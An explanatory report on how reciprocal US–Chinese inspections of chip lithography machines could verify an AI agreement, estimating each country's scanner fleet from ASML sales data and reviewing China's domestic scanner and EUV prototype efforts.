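# Reciprocal inspection of US and Chinese chip lithography machines

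## What would US–Chinese inspections of lithography machines have to check?

Lithography machines, or scanners, use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Every factory that makes advanced computer chips depends on them, including those that make the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). If the United States and China agreed to limit those processors, each would want to know how many more the other could produce, and one way to find out would be to count and inspect the other's scanners. No such agreement exists, and researchers have only partly sketched how the inspections could work.

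### How a scanner prints a chip

Chips are made on wafers, which are discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The factory, or fab, coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film and loads it into a lithography machine called a scanner. The scanner shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and lenses or mirrors focus the image on the film, usually at a quarter of its original size. The mask and wafer slide past a narrow band of light in opposite directions, which gives the scanner its name. The machine then steps to the next patch of the wafer and repeats the exposure. Other equipment later develops the film and etches the pattern into the material below or fills it with metal, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer. An advanced chip takes dozens of these rounds, and each layer has to line up with the one before to within a few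 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

A simple formula gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. A fab can lower the factor k₁ by improving its masks, film and lighting, but for dense lines in a single exposure k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. Beyond that limit, finer patterns need a shorter wavelength or a larger aperture, and most advances in the machines have come from changing those two numbers.

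| Type of scanner | Wavelength | Largest NA | Finest half-pitch in one exposure (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry deep ultraviolet, older | 248 nm | 0.93 | 80 nm |
| Dry deep ultraviolet, newer | 193 nm | 0.93 | 57 nm |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet | 193 nm | 1.35 | 38 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet, "high-NA" | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm |

Dry machines have air between the last lens and the wafer. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines hold a thin layer of water there, which lets the numerical aperture rise above 1, a value that no lens can reach in air. They are the most advanced type that China can import. Air and glass absorb the light that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use, so the beam travels through a vacuum and bounces off mirrors. A laser produces this light by turning droplets of molten tin into plasma some 50,000 times a second.

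Immersion scanners can be used to make modern AI chips, even though the formula puts such fine features well beyond a single exposure. Fabs do this through multi-patterning, which means exposing one layer several times to print finer features than one exposure allows. "7-nanometre" is the name of a chip generation and does not correspond to any measurement on the chip. In the 7-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, the tightest metal lines repeat every 40 nanometres. That is a half-pitch of 20 nanometres, about half the smallest half-pitch an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. The fab can print every second line first, 80 nanometres apart, and then print the missing lines in the gaps with a second mask. In a related technique, the fab prints once, grows a thin film on both sides of each line, and removes the line itself, leaving two narrow lines in its place.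 Repeating the process turns each original line into four.

TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018 without EUV, and used that process to make Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has since reached the same generation with imported immersion machines. Making chips this way requires extra exposures, which take up machine time. Each exposure has to align exactly with the last, so small alignment errors ruin more of the chips.

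Multi-patterning makes inspection harder because the same immersion scanner can print chips for cars one month and layers of a 7-nanometre AI chip the next, with no change to the hardware. An inspector could learn the machine's capabilities from its nameplate, but would need the masks or production records to find out what it has been printing. Those are among a chipmaker's most closely guarded secrets.

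### Why an agreement might count these machines

Very few companies make scanners. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial maker of EUV machines and sells most of the world's immersion machines. In Japan, Nikon makes immersion and dry machines, and Canon makes older dry types and a stamping tool that presses patterns into the film instead of projecting them. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the best-known Chinese maker, has mainly sold machines for less advanced work. Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a younger company, built an immersion machine that SMIC was testing in 2025. American fabs import their scanners from the Netherlands and Japan.

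The machines are also hard to hide in transit and expensive to waste. An EUV scanner is about as large as a bus, weighs well over 100 tonnes, travels in dozens of freight containers and costs around $200 million, or nearly twice that for the high-NA version. Immersion machines are smaller and cost tens of millions. Both need clean rooms and stable floors, and specialist crews must install them. Neither has a good substitute. Electron beams can draw finer lines than any scanner, but they are far too slow for mass production because they draw the lines one after another.

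Each machine also has a limited output, so a count of machines can be converted into an upper limit on chip production. As an illustration, an immersion scanner that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 1.75 million exposures a year. If a 7-nanometre wafer needs 60 immersion exposures, that is enough for about 29,000 finished wafers. At 60 large AI chips per wafer, the total is about 1.75 million chips, of which half or more may be faulty. A real fab spreads the layers over many machines, but a single undeclared scanner could add production on roughly this scale if the rest of the production line had the capacity to match.

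The number of machines sets only a loose ceiling on AI chip production, because most immersion scanners print chips that have nothing to do with AI. A cap low enough to restrict AI production through machine numbers alone would also restrict the supply of chips for phones, cars and industrial equipment. AI processors also need stacks of fast memory, and memory fabs use the same kinds of scanner. A list that covered only processor factories would leave out machines that a country could move between memory and processor production.

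### What published proposals say about chip production

Most research on verifying AI agreements starts with the chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and co-authors, is an early example that includes inspections of semiconductor factories in its survey of methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Scher and Thiergart, describes the process in more detail. Inspectors would first locate AI chips, either by using visits to check a country's own report or by monitoring the fabs that make them. They would then track the chips with security cameras in data centres or with tamper-resistant devices that report a chip's position. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because such sites may be hard to detect and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and easier to watch.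 They list tracking that supply chain among the measures that need an early start.

A year later the same research group, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest AI training runs. It would find existing chips, track new ones as they leave production, and monitor their use. Any concentration of computing power above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft's non-proliferation rules also cover chipmaking equipment, with export controls on both chips and "chip manufacturing inputs".

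That threshold helps explain the appeal of monitoring further up the supply chain. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, which a few people could carry into an ordinary office building, while a scanner is too large to move that way. However, a scanner count covers only future production, not the millions of AI chips already in service, so it could support such a treaty but hardly replace tracking chips. Scher and colleagues also warn that delay makes supply-chain bottlenecks more likely to ease. That concern is especially relevant to scanners because China is trying to build its own.

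The broadest of these studies is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance, and it sorts agreements by how well states could check them. States could already verify agreements to share chips or pool resources, within political limits, but they can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, because a state would have to prove something about its computations without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort could change that. Counting lithography machines avoids this problem because an inspector can see the scanners directly. But it involves a trade-off between transparency and security, which the report also discusses, because a foreign inspector on the floor of a fab may see a great deal besides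 the number of scanners.

### What Washington and Beijing have actually agreed

Official contact between the US and China on AI grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, but it did not cover inspections of lithography machines. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not part of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

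Xi Jinping then visited Washington. The summit closed without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But a day later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the countries would set up a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The two countries planned to use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

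Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions inspections or a formal session of the new dialogue.

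The two governments remain opponents on chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls outlasted the meeting. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Outside government, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, draws on the two countries' past cooperation to study how far they could cooperate on verification. The governments therefore have a channel for talks and research to draw on, but they are not negotiating about scanners.

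### The vocabulary of inspection

The established terms of arms control apply easily to lithography machines. An agreement would begin with a declaration, each party's official list of its machines and sites. Suppose a country declares ten immersion scanners, six at one fab and four at another, with the model and serial number of each. Inspectors then carry out routine inspections, which are visits to declared sites under agreed rules. At the first fab everything matches. At the second they find three immersion scanners and an old dry machine where the fourth should be. A declared immersion scanner is missing, so the declaration fails on correctness, which means that something in it is untrue.

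Now suppose that all ten machines are where the country declared them, but it keeps an eleventh in another building. Everything in the declaration is true, but it lacks completeness. Inspectors could visit the two declared fabs every week and never learn of the eleventh machine. To find it, they need an outside lead, such as a shipping record, a satellite image or an informant. They then need the right to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site that the country did not declare. Agreements usually limit this right with an inspection quota, the number of visits that a party may make, or must accept, in a year.

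Correctness is easier to check than completeness. Inspectors would need to confirm the number of scanners at each site, their type and identity, whether they work, and whether they are still there at the next visit. Seals and cameras could monitor them between visits, much as Scher and Thiergart suggest for chips in data centres. To check completeness, inspectors would have to establish that there are no undeclared scanners, and finding none in one building does not rule them out elsewhere.

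### Three meanings of "reciprocal"

Both governments would insist that inspections be reciprocal, but that could mean at least three things. Equal rights means that each side has the same powers, such as the same quota of visits. Equal burden means that each side bears the same cost and intrusion. Equal assurance means that each side has the same chance of catching the other if it cheats. The three standards would roughly coincide if the two countries had similar industries, but when the industries are unequal, inspections can meet one standard and fail another, as a small invented case shows.

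Country A has 10 relevant sites and Country B has 40. Country A's fabs are more advanced, so a visit there disrupts more production and costs $2 million, compared with $1 million in Country B. Each country is breaking the rules at exactly one site. Inspectors have no leads, so they choose sites at random. They never visit the same site twice in a year, and they always recognise a violation. The chance of finding a country's violation in a given year is therefore the number of visits to that country divided by its number of sites.

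| Standard | Visits to A | Visits to B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Chance of catching A | Chance of catching B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | 5 | 5 | $10 million | $5 million | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equal burden | 5 | 10 | $10 million | $10 million | 50% | 25% |
| Equal assurance | 5 | 20 | $10 million | $20 million | 50% | 50% |

If both countries have the same inspection quota, Country A pays twice as much as Country B and is four times as likely to be caught, which its negotiators would call unfair. Raising Country B's quota until the odds match would make it accept four times as many inspections as Country A and pay twice as much, so its negotiators would have an equally good complaint. A quota that equalizes the burden lies between these two and gives Country A a one-in-four chance of catching Country B.

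The case assumes that both countries know how many sites there are, but in reality a hidden scanner may be at a site that is on nobody's list. The number of sites to divide by is then uncertain, so the parties can estimate equal assurance and argue about it, but not calculate it. The table also treats every violation as equally serious, although a concealed EUV machine would add far more capacity for advanced chips than a concealed immersion machine, and an old dry machine would add almost none. How much the three standards diverge between the United States and China therefore depends on which machines each country has and where they are.

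## How do the two fleets differ?

The United States has a small number of EUV scanners, the most advanced type, and China has a large number of immersion scanners, the next most advanced. At the end of 2025, fabs in the United States probably had about 40 EUV machines. China had no commercial EUV machines, but it had bought roughly 260 immersion machines since 2021, in addition to those it already had. Both figures are estimates because ASML publishes its sales by machine type and by country, but doesn't break down each country's sales by type.

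### Who has the machines, and where

| Country | Owner | Main sites | Products | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intel | Oregon, Arizona | Processors | EUV (high-NA in Oregon), immersion, dry |
| United States | TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona | Processors, including AI chips | EUV, immersion, dry |
| United States | Samsung | Taylor and Austin, Texas | Processors | EUV at Taylor, older types at Austin |
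| United States | Micron | Idaho, Virginia | Memory | Mainly immersion and dry |
| United States | GlobalFoundries, Texas Instruments and others | New York, Texas, Utah and elsewhere | Less advanced chips | Immersion and dry |
| China | SMIC | Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen, Tianjin | Processors, down to 7 nm | Immersion, dry |
| China | Hua Hong | Shanghai, Wuxi | Less advanced chips | Immersion, dry |
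| China | CXMT | Hefei, Beijing | Working memory (DRAM) | Immersion, dry |
| China | YMTC | Wuhan | Storage memory (NAND) | Immersion, dry |
| China | Fabs linked to Huawei | Shenzhen, Qingdao | Processors, memory | Immersion, dry |
| China | Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC | Xi'an, Wuxi, Nanjing | Memory, less advanced processors | Immersion, dry |

Intel's development site in Oregon has the most unusual machines on the list. ASML (2026) said in January that it had shipped eight high-NA EUV machines worldwide, six of which were in operation. Intel received the first in late 2023 and a second in 2024. It then bought the first unit of the improved model, the EXE:5200B, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Intel therefore has at least three of the eight. Its newest factory, in Arizona, uses standard EUV machines, as does TSMC's nearby plant, which began volume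 production in late 2024. Samsung has been equipping its fab in Taylor for EUV production.

The rest of the American fleet is older and more scattered. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, makes processors in New York with immersion machines, and Texas Instruments makes simpler chips at several sites, mostly with dry ones. Some American machines came from companies other than ASML. Intel bought immersion machines from Nikon for many years, and in 2024 Canon shipped one of its stamping tools to a research consortium in Austin. A declaration based only on ASML's records would miss these machines.

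The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* found that export controls have kept every ASML EUV machine out of China since 2019. A state-backed Chinese project has built a prototype EUV machine, but it was far from making working chips when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. China's most advanced production therefore depends on immersion machines, nearly all of which came from ASML.

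*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, provides the best public evidence on the buyers. The committee obtained sales data from ASML and four other equipment makers. All five counted SMIC's Beijing company among their 30 largest Chinese customers, and all five sold to a Beijing affiliate of CXMT. The committee also described a group of newer fabs with ties to Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips. ASML had applied for US licences to send items to two of these fabs, SwaySure and SiEn, and to its own Chinese repair subsidiaries. A third, PXW, specialises in advanced processors and is close to other fabs in Huawei's network. This matters to inspectors because a machine can move between companies in the network without travelling far.

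The fleets differ as much in ownership as in hardware. State-owned companies provided 69% of the five suppliers' Chinese revenue in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, so the Chinese government could order many fabs to admit inspectors. The US government would have to get access from private companies, and two of the three main owners of EUV machines in the United States are foreign. China would have the same problem on a smaller scale with its Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs.

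### ASML's sales by country

Estimates of either fleet start from ASML's accounts. ASML (2025) assigns each sale to the country where the customer's facilities are and reports the totals in euros. The shares in this table are therefore by value, and they cover servicing and upgrades as well as new machines.

| Location of customer's facilities | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 sales (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
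| China | 26% | 36% | 29% | 9.5 |
| Taiwan | 29% | 15% | 26% | 8.3 |
| South Korea | 25% | 23% | 25% | 8.2 |
| United States | 11% | 16% | 13% | 4.1 |
| Japan | 2% | 4% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Elsewhere | 6% | 6% | 3% | 1.1 |

News reports often give China a larger share because they leave out servicing. ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* put China at 33% of system sales in 2025, down from 41% the year before, and the United States at 12%, down from 17%. Tom's Hardware printed the same percentages for China but mistakenly described them as shares of the number of machines, which makes China's purchases in 2024 look about a third smaller than they were.

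According to the committee's data, China bought 70% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024, 64% of the dry scanners and 59% of all its lithography machines. ASML sold 129 immersion and 245 dry machines that year, so about 90 immersion and 157 dry machines went to China, or 247 in total. At ASML's average prices, roughly €75 million for an immersion machine and €13 million for a dry one, those machines would have cost about €8.8 billion. That is 40% of ASML's system sales, almost the same as the 41% in the news reports, so 59% by number and 41% by value describe the same purchases. China's share is lower by value because it can't buy EUV machines, which cost more than twice as much as immersion machines.

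Adding up annual sales would also not give the number of machines installed. It would count some machines twice, because ASML buys back some of its old machines, refurbishes them and sells them to other customers. It would also include machines that fabs have since scrapped or moved abroad. In its annual results, ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new and 27 used lithography machines in 2025. Sales can also be recorded later than deliveries. ASML records the sale of a new type of machine only after the customer has installed and accepted it, and by the end of 2025 it had shipped eight high-NA machines but recorded only six sales. A declaration would need to list every machine on site, whether or not the sale was complete.

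### How many immersion machines does China have?

The most cited recent estimate comes from *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 paper by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The paper multiplies the 129 immersion machines that ASML sold worldwide in 2024 by China's 70% share to estimate that about 90 went to China. It puts China's whole fleet at "several hundred" machines but does not show how it reached that total.

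The 70% figure seems solid, but it has only one origin. Fedasiuk and Torres took it from *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. The committee had published the same figure earlier, using data from ASML. The committee and both think tanks want tighter export controls, which is a reason to read their forecasts with care. But the 70% figure describes past sales and is consistent with the revenue figures in ASML's accounts.

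The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a number that at first seems hard to square with this. It says that China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. Strictly speaking, DUV includes dry machines, and China bought about 247 DUV machines of all types in 2024 alone. The figure makes sense only if it refers to immersion machines. On that reading, the two estimates fit together well:

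| Year | Immersion machines ASML sold worldwide | China's share | Machines to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 81 | 16% (implied) | 13 (remainder) |
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | 56 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | 90 |
| Total | 416 | 43% | 180 |

The shares for 2022 to 2024 come from the committee and account for 167 of the 180 machines. That leaves 13 for 2021, which is believable because China was a much smaller customer that year. The 180 therefore include the 90 machines in the think tank's estimate, and adding the two figures would count those machines twice.

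The total for 2025 has to be estimated from revenue. China's 33% share of ASML's system sales was worth about €8.1 billion. If China had bought every dry scanner ASML sold that year and half of its measuring equipment, the remaining money would have covered about 75 immersion machines. With a smaller share of those cheaper products, it could have bought about 90. That brings the total for 2021 to 2025 to between 255 and 270. SMIC and the foreign-owned memory fabs already had immersion machines before 2021, so the fleet can fairly be described as "several hundred" and is likely 300 or more.

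Nikon's machines add some uncertainty. The AI Futures Project cites data that give ASML 98.7% of the immersion market in 2024, while the American Enterprise Institute paper gives it 90%. If both figures are shares of machines sold, other makers sold about two machines worldwide that year by the first figure and about 14 by the second. Neither number would change the overall comparison of the fleets, but the difference of about 12 machines would be a serious gap in a declaration.

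Most of the recent imports are from the NXT:1980i family, which can make 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning. The committee found that China bought newer models until Dutch export rules stopped the sales in late 2023, and then nearly tripled its orders for the 1980i between 2023 and 2024.

China also has many more dry machines, including nearly 300 that it bought in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 ASML said it had almost 1,400 units in China, a figure still cited in discussions of the Chinese fleet. The figure is now out of date, and by some reports it included machines that measure wafers rather than print them. Those machines could be a large share of the total, since 208 of the 535 systems ASML sold worldwide in 2025 were for measurement and inspection.

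The growth of China's fleet may be slowing. In October 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he expected sales to China to fall significantly in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). But he had earlier expected China to provide a little over 25% of ASML's system sales in 2025, and it provided 33%.

### How many EUV machines are on US soil?

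ASML's accounts do not give the number of EUV machines it sold in each country, but they allow an upper estimate for the United States. From 2023 to 2025, ASML's sales to customers there came to €11.8 billion. In the same period it sold 145 EUV machines worldwide at an average price of about €200 million. At that price, €11.8 billion would buy about 59 machines. The true number must be lower, because these customers also paid for servicing, immersion machines and other equipment.

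Taking out servicing leaves about €9.1 billion for machines. This figure uses the American shares of system sales for 2024 and 2025, and assumes that in 2023 servicing made up the same portion of sales in the United States as it did worldwide. EUV made up 65% of machine spending by ASML's customers outside China in 2024 and 71% in 2025, so two-thirds is a reasonable middle estimate of its share of the €9.1 billion. The share could be lower if older American fabs were buying heavily, or higher because Intel, TSMC and Samsung were all building advanced fabs.

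| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spending on ASML machines, 2023–25 | €9.1 billion | €9.1 billion | €9.1 billion |
| Share spent on EUV | 50% | 67% | 85% |
| EUV machines bought at €200 million each | 23 | 30 | 39 |
| EUV machines already there before 2023 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 28 | 40 | 54 |

The least certain number in the table is the estimate of 5 to 15 machines that arrived before 2023, which is a guess. Most of those were at Intel, which was only beginning to use EUV in production. The calculation also assumes that no machines have since left the country and that American buyers paid average prices, although Intel's high-NA machines cost more. The total has probably risen since, as ASML expected its EUV sales to grow strongly in 2026.

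The same method gives a rough upper limit on recent American purchases of immersion machines. In the middle case, about €3 billion is left after EUV purchases, enough for 40 immersion machines in three years if the fabs bought nothing else. China probably bought more than 220 in the same period. These figures are a poor guide to the size of the whole American immersion fleet, because Intel, Micron and GlobalFoundries bought many of their machines long before 2023.

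An inspector could settle most of this uncertainty in a few weeks. ASML sold every EUV machine in the United States, and they are installed at only a handful of sites. The Chinese immersion fleet is several times larger, belongs to more companies and includes second-hand machines.

### How many immersion machines equal one EUV machine?

Negotiators might want to put both fleets on one scale, for example by counting each EUV machine as several immersion machines. The simplest way is to compare the machine time that each needs to print the same layer of a chip. ASML's newest standard EUV machine has reached 230 wafers an hour. China's NXT:1980i machines print between 275 and 330, according to the American Enterprise Institute paper. The immersion machine is faster at a single exposure, but it may need two, three or four exposures to print what EUV prints in one. At 275 wafers an hour, the comparison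 looks like this:

| How the fab prints one fine layer | Seconds per wafer | Machine-hours per wafer | Relative to EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EUV exposure | 15.7 | 0.0043 | 1.0 |
| Two immersion exposures | 26.2 | 0.0073 | 1.7 |
| Three immersion exposures | 39.3 | 0.0109 | 2.5 |
| Four immersion exposures | 52.4 | 0.0145 | 3.3 |

For this one layer, an EUV machine does the work of about two to three immersion machines. Earlier EUV models print about 160 wafers an hour, which would lower the ratio to between 1.2 and 2.3.

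Over a whole chip, the difference shrinks, because EUV is useful only for the finest layers. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, of which about a dozen are critical enough to need double or quadruple exposures. A fab that printed those 12 layers with EUV and the other 68 with immersion machines would need 0.30 machine-hours per wafer. A fab with no EUV machines would need 0.42 machine-hours, or 1.4 times as many, if it used four immersion exposures for each critical layer, and only 1.1 times as many if it used two.

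Those ratios are lower than the paper's estimate that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. That estimate is still possible if dry machines handle many of the less demanding layers. If only 20 of the 68 other steps need an immersion machine, and both totals exclude the dry steps, the ratio rises to between 1.3 and 2.0. The number of machines of one type needed to match one of the other therefore depends on how a fab divides its work, which an inspector could not learn by looking at the machines.

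Machine time also doesn't account for chips that fail. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of SMIC's chips work. If a fab needs 2.5 times as much machine time for a layer and only half as many of its chips work, it uses five times as much machine time on that layer per working chip. As features get smaller, the extra exposures and failed chips eventually make production too expensive, however many immersion machines a country has.

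A fixed exchange rate would also misvalue the machines in a fab that had only one type. EUV machines can't replace a whole immersion fleet economically, and advanced fabs need both. Of the 327 lithography machines ASML sold in 2025, 279 were DUV, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. A treaty that let the United States give up 20 immersion machines to keep 10 EUV machines could leave its fabs with too few immersion machines to finish their wafers.

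The size of China's fleet is also a poor guide to its AI chip production. Fedasiuk and Torres calculated that the 90 or so machines China bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. The previous section's example of one scanner exposing enough layers for 29,000 wafers a year gives a similar figure of 2.6 million. Fedasiuk and Torres also report that Huawei wanted 1.6 million processor dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer, in 2026. At 60 dies per wafer, with half of them working, Huawei would need about 53,000 wafers, or the full output of two scanners. If only 20% worked, it would need five scanners.

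Real production lines need many more machines than that, because fabs dedicate scanners to particular layers and lose time to maintenance and testing. But even ten times as many would be only 20 to 50 machines out of a fleet of perhaps 300. The rest could keep making ordinary chips. Fast memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor also limit China's output, and the House Select Committee on the CCP cites assessments that memory is a key constraint. A declaration to inspectors that was 98% complete could still leave out six immersion machines, enough in theory to meet Huawei's entire 2026 target.

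### The machines in Taiwan and South Korea

A comparison of machines in the United States and China leaves out most of the production that American AI companies depend on. Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips but do not make them. TSMC makes most of their advanced processors in Taiwan, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory used with them. TSMC's Arizona plant has begun to make AI processors, but its capacity is small compared with that of the company's fabs in Taiwan.

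ASML's sales reflect this. From 2023 to 2025 it sold €42.3 billion of equipment and services in Taiwan and South Korea, 3.6 times as much as in the United States. ASML attributes the growth there in 2025 to customers expanding capacity for AI-related demand. Of the 145 EUV machines it sold in those three years, about 30, or one in five, went to the United States by the estimate above. If the others were distributed like ASML's total sales outside China and the United States, about 100 went to Taiwan and South Korea.

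The choice of what to count would change the American total far more than the Chinese one. If machines were counted by location, the United States would declare the 40 or so EUV machines on its territory, including TSMC's and Samsung's. If they were counted by the owner's nationality, TSMC's and Samsung's machines would drop out, and Intel's machines in Ireland would be added. If they were counted by who buys the chips, much of TSMC's capacity in Taiwan would be included, but the same scanners also make chips for customers in other countries, so the parties would need production records to work out each country's share.

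Each of these rules would cause trouble. Beijing could object that a territorial count left out most of the American AI chip supply. To include Taiwan, Washington would need the consent of the Taiwanese government and TSMC, and it would have to decide whether Chinese inspectors could enter fabs on an island that Beijing claims. South Korea would also have to agree to open its memory fabs. In China, a territorial count would cover almost all of the country's own advanced production, along with some Korean-owned and Taiwanese-owned fabs that mainly serve foreign companies.

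## What could either country build or move without declaring it?

ASML, Nikon and Canon made almost every scanner in the two fleets, so companies in third countries have records of those sales. That is starting to change. China has begun producing immersion scanners and is testing an EUV prototype, and two American start-ups are developing equipment that a treaty written around today's scanners might not cover.

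### China's own scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build advanced scanners since 2002, when it began work on a dry 193-nanometre machine under a state contract. That effort fell well short, according to the AI Futures Project, and the government had to start another in 2008. SMEE's only steady sales have been of scanners that use 365-nanometre light, an older technology than DUV. Most of these seem to have gone to packaging plants, which enclose finished chips and connect them to other parts. A 248-nanometre model earned about $50 million in the early 2010s, but SMEE dropped it for lack of interest.

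Sources disagree about SMEE's dry 193-nanometre machine, the SSA600. The AI Futures Project found that sales have been negligible since the first prototype in 2011, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* says the model was in mass production by May 2025. The status of the immersion model, the SSA800, is less in doubt because no fab is known to have used it. It is a "28-nanometre" machine, meaning it should be able to make chips of that generation without multi-patterning. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder wrote online that the company had built one, but the post soon disappeared.

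Two years later SMEE won a government contract, worth about $16 million, for a machine with "800" in its model number, and the rumours returned. The machine turned out to be a 248-nanometre scanner that prints features of 110 nanometres. Inspectors should be wary of identifying Chinese machines by model number.

Yuliangsheng, founded in Shanghai in 2022, appears to have moved faster. Its parent company is SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker that grew out of Huawei. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28-nanometre immersion machine and hoped to make 7-nanometre chips with it through multi-patterning. The newspaper compared the design to a machine ASML released in 2008. *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025), TrendForce's summary of the report, says early results were promising and most of the parts were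 Chinese. Such machines usually need at least a year of adjustment when new before a fab can rely on them.

The newest company is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which two state-owned shareholders set up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. It has no website. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported on 27 July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion scanners, but did not name it. The next day, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, for Reuters, identified the company as Aishengna, citing one unnamed source. The source said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Company and recruitment records partly support this by showing that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address. The plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and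 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers.

Reports conflict on whether any of these machines have reached a fab. Potkin's source said the design needed more testing, and The Information expected deliveries later in the year. But two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said Aishengna had delivered its first five. In September, TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) still described the five as planned for the year. The accounts may count test machines differently, since Yuliangsheng had reportedly sent three to fabs by the end of 2025.

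If Aishengna meets both targets, China will have about 25 of these scanners at the end of 2027, compared with perhaps 300 or more imported immersion machines. The domestic scanners are unlikely to be as productive. Potkin's source said they were far from matching ASML's, and the maker has published no figures for speed or alignment. But Huawei's AI chip target for 2026 would need only an estimated 20 to 50 immersion machines in practice (see the previous section), so even a small domestic output could matter to an agreement.

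### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The most important undeclared machine known to the public is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The team could not make it as compact as ASML's machines, so they built it many times larger, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor.

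The builders took components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. Two of Reuters' sources said the prototype also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them, with a camera filming each desk. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers. Some recruits received identity cards under false names.

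China's main weakness is optics. Its suppliers reportedly can't yet make mirrors as smooth as the ones the German company Zeiss makes for ASML's machines. According to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, if one of Zeiss's mirrors were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car.

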